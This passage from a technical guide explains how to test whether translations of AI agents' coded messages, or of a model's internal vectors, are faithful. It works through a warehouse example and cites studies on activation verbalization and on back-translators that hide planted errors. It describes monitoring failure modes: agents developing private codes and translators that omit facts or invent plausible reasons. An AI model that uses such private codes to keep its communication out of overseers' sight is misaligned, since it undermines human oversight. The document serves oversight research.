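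Despite this result, translations of agent messages can be useful to readers. The predictor had seen everything the model had, but a warehouse supervisor doesn't see the docks or the crate's label, and a translation can describe both. The result does apply when the supervisor has the sender's full input as well as its messages. The translation is then useful only if it adds something to the input, such as what the sender chose to pass on or what it concluded.

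Even when a description contains something new, that information may not have come from the vector. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, looked at two methods in which one language model describes the vectors of another. On questions such as which currency a country uses, the better method got 64 percent right for a Llama model. The same kind of model also got 64 percent by reading the text without the vectors. For a Ministral model, reading the text was better, at 68 percent against 61.

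They then trained a target model on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods. When the facts were wholly made up, including the names of the foods, neither method recovered any of them. When the facts were ordinary but shuffled among the people, the descriptions matched stereotypes about the names better than they matched what the target had learned. In a last variation, only the describing model had learned the facts, and this made no visible difference to the results. Averaged over six kinds of fact, the two methods were right 37 and 27 percent of the time, compared with 35 and 24 percent when the target had learned the facts too. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, since each kind of fact had at most ten possible values.

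A translator of agent messages makes the same mistake if it takes "fragile" from the order sheet instead of the code. To measure how much this affects readers' predictions, the tester can have the same translator write a translation from the context alone, without the message. Suppose that in the earlier example this translation raised readers' accuracy from 48 to 55 percent, because the translator is better at guessing than they are. The full translation raised it to 62 percent, so the message accounts for only 7 of the 14 points gained.

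### What the test misses

Readers' predictions also depend on what they already know. An experienced warehouse worker might know that crates for the north dock are usually fragile and do well with B's translations, while a newcomer might not know what to do with A's. People and models don't always share background facts either. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that explains that omnivores can use chopsticks. A reader who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect the model to say that pigs can use chopsticks, but the model may not think that pigs are omnivores. The readers in the test should know roughly as much as the people who will use the translations, because a result from experts won't apply to everyone else.

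A translation can also be persuasive and wrong. In Hong and Roth's study, people's confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale after they read the explanations, but their accuracy barely changed. One participant predicted the model correctly without the explanation, then read its comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. This may be worse for a supervisor than having no translation, since confident people probably check less.

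Asking readers whether a translation seems good can't replace testing whether it helps them predict what the agents will do. Chen and colleagues had people rate explanations for correctness and coherence, and the ratings had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how well the explanations let readers predict the model. The raters agreed with one another at 0.38, so noise in the ratings doesn't explain the result. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that higher-rated explanations were more helpful, but their data don't rule out a modest connection.

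Rare behaviour is easy to miss in this test, as in the other two. If the loader does something one time in a hundred, a random sample of 50 situations will probably contain no case of it, so the tester has to seek such situations out. Nobody can do this for behaviour that hasn't happened yet, so a good score covers only the range of situations in the test.

When agents act partly at random, this limits how accurately any reader can predict them, just as it limits self-agreement in the substitution test. If the loader drives slowly after K1 nine times in ten, nobody can reliably predict its speed more than 90 percent of the time. The same limit applies to the facts group, so the comparison stays fair, but the gap between the groups shrinks and the result gets noisier. Karvonen and colleagues removed behaviour that shifted for no apparent reason, such as a story whose heroine changed from Sarah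 to Anna after small changes to the prompt, and reached the same conclusions with those cases left in. A supervisor will still meet such behaviour, so a tester who removes it should say how much there was.

Asking readers for a probability instead of a single answer works better for such agents. The tester scores each probability by its squared difference from the outcome, which is 1 if the loader drove slowly and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. For a loader that drives slowly nine times in ten, a reader who always says 90 percent averages 0.09, one who is certain of slow driving averages 0.10, and one who says 50 percent averages 0.25. The first two scores are close, but the reader who knows that the loader sometimes drives fast does better, and a supervisor who is certain of slow driving would be wrong one time in ten.

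## Combining the tests and reaching a verdict

A supervisor who runs all three tests may get scores that disagree. The warehouse has a known key, so its scores show which faults produce which results.

| Test | A (accurate) | B (omits the crate) | C (states the opposite) | D (invents the floor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution, dock and speed | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Substitution, shelf | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
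| Round trip, back-translator trained together | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Round trip, independent back-translator | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Readers, dock and speed | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Readers, shelf | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Readers, what the scout saw | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

B scores 50 percent on every test, so any of them will detect an omission if the sample includes messages where the missing fact matters. C fails every test except the round trip with its own partner. D passes all three tests in their simplest form, and only a later action, a question about the scout's situation or an independent back-translator exposes it.

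Even then, D is not penalized for its false claim about the floor. To catch this claim, the tester can ask readers how likely the floor is to be wet. Suppose the floor is wet half the time, whatever the crate. Readers of A and B know nothing about the floor and should answer 50 percent, which gives a squared error of 0.25. Readers of D are certain but wrong half the time, so their average squared error is 0.5. The tester can find such questions by turning every claim in a translation into a question and looking up the answer in the sender's record.

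A test for false claims needs to be paired with a test for omissions, because a translator can avoid false claims by writing very little. Denamganaï points out that "the model is processing text" is true of every vector, so a translator rewarded only for truth could score well with empty sentences. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) saw a mild version of this problem in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. When they rewarded a translator of internal vectors for true claims throughout training, its descriptions became vague. Adding the reward only for the last 50 rounds made the claims more accurate with little loss elsewhere.

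### Why one combined score is a poor summary

D's seven scores average 71 percent and B's average 50, but the difference mostly reflects how many rows of each kind the table has. Requiring a pass on every test can reject good translators. If five tests each wrongly fail a good translator 5 percent of the time, independently of one another, 23 percent of good translators will fail at least one.

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, audited a combined score of this kind. The system answers questions from databases and withholds answers with low confidence. Its designers had chosen the weights and thresholds by judgement. On the first benchmark, a correct answer outscored a wrong one only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, and the system withheld 36 percent of its correct answers. Nearly all the useful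 information came from asking the model the same question five times and checking whether the answers agreed. The combined score lost most of that information because it took the lower of the agreement score and a checklist score, which dropped to zero if the answer contained any unsupported claim, even in a side comment.

They then wrote a rule based mainly on agreement and fixed it before collecting any answers on a second benchmark. On that benchmark, the rule withheld 9 percent of correct answers, while the original score withheld 49 percent. The setting is different, but someone testing translations can also fix the pass marks before collecting results. The test scores should stay separate, because the pattern of passes and failures helps locate the fault.

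### When the tests disagree

| Result | Likely cause | What to run next |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip passes, substitution fails | The translator uses words in a private sense, like C | An independent back-translator |
| | The receiver doesn't understand natural language | Plain messages written by a person |
| | The back-translator restores what the translation lost | Round trips on translations with planted errors |
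| Substitution passes, readers fail | The receiver does the right thing for the wrong reason, as with D | A later action, and questions about the sender's situation |
| | The receiver fills in the gaps from what it can see | The same test with the receiver's own evidence hidden |
| | Readers don't know the receiver's habits | The same questions to readers who have the true facts |
| Readers pass, round trip fails | Two codes mean the same thing | The receiver's behaviour after the original and the returned message |
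| | The back-translator is weak | Back-translation of people's descriptions |
| | The questions miss something that the translation leaves out | New questions about messages that came back changed |

When only the round trip passes, the plain messages should come first, because they take almost no effort. Then the scores from the two back-translators should be compared. In Dingeto's artificial systems, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction, the score fell by between 0.17 and 0.38 with an independent back-translator when the pair had developed private codes. It fell by only about 0.003 when Dingeto had first trained the underlying model to keep the facts readable. A large gap is therefore a warning sign of private codes, though a weak independent back-translator can also cause a large gap.

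If a translation passes the substitution test but its readers fail, it helps to look at which questions they get wrong. Suppose a loader with cameras reads the crate's label, so that B passes the substitution test. Readers of B will still get the speed wrong, while readers of D will get the speed right but the shelf wrong.

When readers do well, a failed round trip is the least worrying of the three results, since the returned message may differ in a way that doesn't matter. Cao and colleagues classified by hand 265 faulty round trips from English to Chinese and back. In 148 of them, the error was in singular and plural, which Chinese nouns usually don't mark. Of the other 117, the error came from the outward translation in 87 and from the return translation in 30.

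They also tried to find the faulty leg automatically, by comparing each translation with the output of two other programs. Their best measure was right 76 percent of the time, only slightly better than the 74 percent they would have gotten by always blaming the outward leg. People's descriptions of what the sender saw are a better tool for agent messages, which rarely have two other translators to compare against.

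Test results can also diverge as a translator trains. Bazzani and Mossing followed twelve training runs of translators for the model Qwen3-8B, each 500 rounds long. Every measure improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, the round-trip reward kept improving and the descriptions became better at revealing a secret word that the model had learned to hide, but they became worse at revealing when a book was written or which technique lay behind the answer to a maths problem. Two measures stayed flat, including the one for whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

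A translation may omit a fact because the vector doesn't contain it, because the fact adds little to the reconstruction, or because the translator hasn't yet learned to report it. A linear probe that finds the fact in the vector rules out the first explanation. Whatever the cause, someone who chooses among saved versions of a translator by round-trip score may pick one that is worse for the intended task.

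### Planting errors to test the tests

Passing every test is weak evidence that a translation is faithful unless the tests would have caught a bad one. The tester can check this by adding errors to some translations and seeing whether the tests detect them.

1. Start from sentences that are known to be right, such as descriptions written from the sender's record. In a translator's own output, the change might fall on a claim that was already false.
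2. Make one change to each sentence. Dingeto found that an edit which changes more than its target can make a claim look several times more important to the score than it is.
3. Mix in unchanged sentences and harmless rewordings, to measure false alarms.
4. Run the tests without telling the people who score them which sentences are which.
5. Count the planted errors that at least one test caught, and the good sentences that a test wrongly flagged.

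The errors should resemble the ones that would hurt the supervisor most.

| Planted error | Correct sentence | Changed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped exception | Use any dock except north | Use any dock |
| Reversed fact | North dock is free | South dock is free |
| Changed number | Wait 12 seconds | Wait 120 seconds |
| Invented reason | Drive slowly, the crate is fragile | Drive slowly, the floor is wet |

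Suppose the tests catch 41 of 50 planted errors, or 82 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 69 to 90 percent. This total can hide a weakness on one type of error. The tests might have caught 11 of 13 dropped exceptions, all 13 reversed facts and 11 of 12 changed numbers, but only 6 of 12 invented reasons. With 12 cases, the interval for invented reasons is wide (25 to 75 percent), but it is enough to show that the tests are unreliable on them.

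Planting errors also shows how much the tests overlap. If two tests each caught 60 percent of errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 84 percent. Misses are usually related; for example, D passes three tests. The tester therefore has to measure the combined rate by counting the planted errors that at least one test catches.

#### What planted errors have shown about translation metrics

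Researchers who study translation between human languages have used this method for years to check their automatic metrics. In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) planted errors of 35 kinds, about 1,000 of each, in English translations from ten languages. For example, they changed "relieve the pain" to "relieve the pleasure" and 1979 to 1997. They then counted how often each of 14 metrics scored the original translation above the damaged one. BLEU did so 79 percent of the time, and the best metric 99 percent.

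For agent messages, the most relevant metrics are the two that need no reference translation, PRISM-QE and COMET-QE. PRISM-QE was right 98 percent of the time. COMET-QE was right 85 percent of the time, but it did no better than chance when the translation was an unrelated sentence, and it did badly when numbers were changed. Its overall rate doesn't show these weaknesses, which is a good reason to include a few absurd errors among the plausible ones. *ACES* (2022) extended this kind of check to 146 language pairs.

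These rates come from comparing two versions of the same sentence, but a supervisor normally has only one. A wrong number may lower a metric's score but still leave it above the pass mark. Karpinska and colleagues found that a wrong number lowered the score on BERTScore, a popular metric, by only 4 percent as much as an empty translation did, while putting the sentence in lower case lowered it by 33 percent as much. No pass mark could reject the wrong number without also rejecting the harmless change to lower case. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses a similar paired comparison for explanations of a model's answers, so the same caution applies. A tester of agent messages should score planted errors against the pass marks that the real test will use.

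Some errors are hard to detect even in pairs. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (2025) reports that the best reference-free metric detected damaged idioms only about 70 percent of the time, and others fell below 60 percent on some kinds of damage. Shorthand that a team of agents invents is probably closer to idiom than to ordinary prose.

#### A back-translator that hid the errors

In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) planted errors in translated manuals for farm machines, where back-translation could let one English-speaking expert check every language. Each altered item had one error in one of 24 languages, such as a service interval of 30 hours changed to 300, or a "must" changed to "should". The test sets also included unmodified text and harmless edits. Oksanen trained one copy of a small language model to translate the text back into English for comparison with the original,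 and another to read the English and the translation together and report differences.

Training the back-translator on the manufacturer's own manuals raised its translation quality scores but also made it conceal many errors that the untrained version had left visible. It did worst on weakened obligations. A plausible reason is that manuals reuse text. In the two test manuals, 69 and 42 percent of the passages appeared word for word in the training manuals. A model that has learned the usual sentence may therefore write it whatever the translation contains. Agents that send the same few kinds of message create the same conditions. An independent back-translator that has learned the logs well could turn "Use any dock" back into the code for "any dock except north", because that is what the scout nearly always sends.

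Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, assumed that a back-translator was unlikely to correct the errors it was meant to reveal. Their method writes questions about an English sentence and answers them twice, once from the sentence and once from a back-translation of its foreign version. Different answers suggest an error. They argued that a good back-translator would at worst add errors and make the method too cautious. They used Google's general-purpose translator, and planted changes of meaning lowered the method's scores much more than planted spelling mistakes did. Their findings and Oksanen's may well both be right, since Oksanen's back-translator had specialised in the kind of text it was checking. To find out which situation applies, the tester can run planted errors through the back-translator and count how many it corrects.

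Oksanen's separate checker caught most of the planted errors but was weak on units and on number changes unlike those in its training. *xCOMET* (2023), a metric that marks errors in translations, was best at catching errors in negations and numbers, and its developers think this may be because its training data contained similar bad translations. A detection rate for planted errors therefore applies best to similar errors, and real errors may be more unusual. If a tool was trained on planted errors, a different person or model should plant the errors used to test it, as Oksanen arranged.

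The other problem was that most of the alerts Oksanen checked on real Finnish translations were false, because Finnish words some instructions differently. The study covers one manufacturer and one small model, and Oksanen presents it as a proof of concept.

### What a clean result allows

Suppose the tests find no errors in 300 translations. If a fraction $p$ of all translations were wrong, and the tests caught every error, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 5 percent when $p$ is about 1 percent. So the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. Whenever the tests find no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of translations tested.

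Because the tests catch only 82 percent of errors, the formula becomes $(1-0.82p)^{300}$, and the upper limit on $p$ rises to about 1.2 percent. If the detection rate is 69 percent, the bottom of its interval, the limit is about 1.4 percent. If the real errors are mostly invented reasons, which the tests caught half the time, the limit is about 2 percent.

The calculation assumes that the messages are independent, but messages from one run often share a code, a context and a mistake. If the 300 messages come from 30 runs, and each run's translations are either all right or all wrong, the sample counts as only 30 independent messages and the limit is 9.5 percent. Taking one message from each of many runs is better than taking many messages from a few.

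If the receiver acts partly at random, the tester also has to define a failure before testing. A workable rule is to run each message several times and count a failure when the translation shifts the receiver's action probabilities by more than a set margin.

The limit applies only to messages like those in the sample. If one message in 100 is a warning, a random sample of 300 contains about three. Even if all three are translated correctly, the translator could still get 63 percent of warnings wrong. To bring the limit for warnings down to 1 percent, the tester needs 300 warnings, all translated correctly, however many ordinary messages are in the sample. If the logs contain fewer, the tester can stage situations that call for a warning, as long as the agents' messages there resemble their real ones.

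### An order of work

The cheap tests can rule out a translator before anyone pays for the expensive ones.

1. Check that the message changes what the receiver does, and measure self-agreement. One set of runs serves every translator that follows.
2. Use a simple program to compare numbers, names and negations in the translation with the sender's record. In Oksanen's study, a rule of this kind caught the changed numbers and units, though it also flagged harmless rewrites.
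3. Run the round trip with whatever back-translator is available. A low score rules the translator out, provided that the back-translator is strong enough.
4. Run the substitution test with its controls, and include at least one later action.
5. Build an independent back-translator, which takes new training data or people to write descriptions.
6. Ask readers to make predictions, using language models first and then people.

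The tester should run the planted errors through each step along with the real translations. If the receiver can't follow natural language, the tester can skip the fourth step and put that effort into the last two.

### Writing the verdict

A verdict should name the property that the translation preserves, since "faithful" alone doesn't tell the reader whether the tester compared actions or beliefs. It should also give the situations, the version of the agents, the controls, the scores and the known gaps. For a larger warehouse, in which the scout can also send warnings, a verdict on translator A might read:

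Translator A's sentences preserve the loader's choice of dock, speed and shelf, and they let readers identify which dock is free and whether the crate is fragile. This verdict applies to scout version 3 and loader version 5, and to ordinary messages that change what the loader does, which are about 40 percent of the traffic. We tested 300 such messages, each from a separate shift. The loader took the same action after the translation as after the code in all 300 cases. It also took the same action in all 300 when given the code again, but in only 84 when given the translation of an unrelated message. Readers identified both the dock and the crate's condition 96 percent of the time, the same rate as readers given the true facts, compared with 31 percent for readers with no translation. The tests caught 41 of 50 planted errors, but only 6 of 12 invented reasons. Probably fewer than about 1.2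 percent of translations of these ordinary messages are wrong. The sample contained three leak warnings, too few to judge, and no test covered the scout's reasons for sending a message.

Sometimes the tests don't settle whether a translator is faithful. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* classifies each effect it measures as positive, negligible or inconclusive, and the same three categories suit a verdict on a translator. An adjusted substitution score with an interval from 40 to 95 percent is inconclusive, even though its midpoint might look like a pass.

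The verdict no longer applies once anyone retrains either agent or replaces its model. It can also become outdated without retraining if the agents invent new shorthand. Regularly testing a small sample of messages helps detect this. If the share of wrong translations rose to 5 percent and the tests catch 82 percent of them, a monthly check of 50 messages would have an 88 percent chance of catching at least one error.

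### Trusting one translation

A supervisor usually has to decide about a single message, such as an instruction to delete a file, and a low failure rate for the translator helps only a little. Suppose 2 percent of translations are wrong, and the tests catch 82 percent of the wrong ones and wrongly flag 5 percent of the good ones. Of 1,000 translations, 20 are wrong, and the tests flag about 16 of them along with 49 good ones. So only about one in four flagged translations is wrong, which fits Oksanen's experience with the Finnish alerts. Among the translations that pass, the share of wrong ones falls from 2 percent to about 0.4 percent.

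That may be good enough for choosing a loading dock but not for deleting a file. The supervisor can then gather evidence about the message itself. The easiest step is to translate it several times and compare the results. In the audit by Venkat and Anjali, agreement between repeated answers was the best sign that the system had answered correctly. But this comparison can't detect a mistake that the translator makes every time. Venkat and Anjali give the example of a database query that counts the sites in one state by looking in the location column. It finds 2 sites instead of 213 because the organisation had stopped filling in that column years before. The query would return 2 on every attempt, and Translator C is just as consistent.

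A supervisor can catch some of these mistakes by answering the same questions from different sources. Ki and colleagues designed their method for someone who must accept or reject one translation in a language they can't read. In simulations on real errors that professional translators had marked, it led to better decisions than other automatic scores did. For an agent message, the supervisor could write questions about the translation ("Which file? Who asked for the deletion?") and answer them once from the translation and once from the sender's record. If the record doesn't answer a question, the supervisor can run a copy of the receiver on the original message in a sandbox and see which file it deletes.
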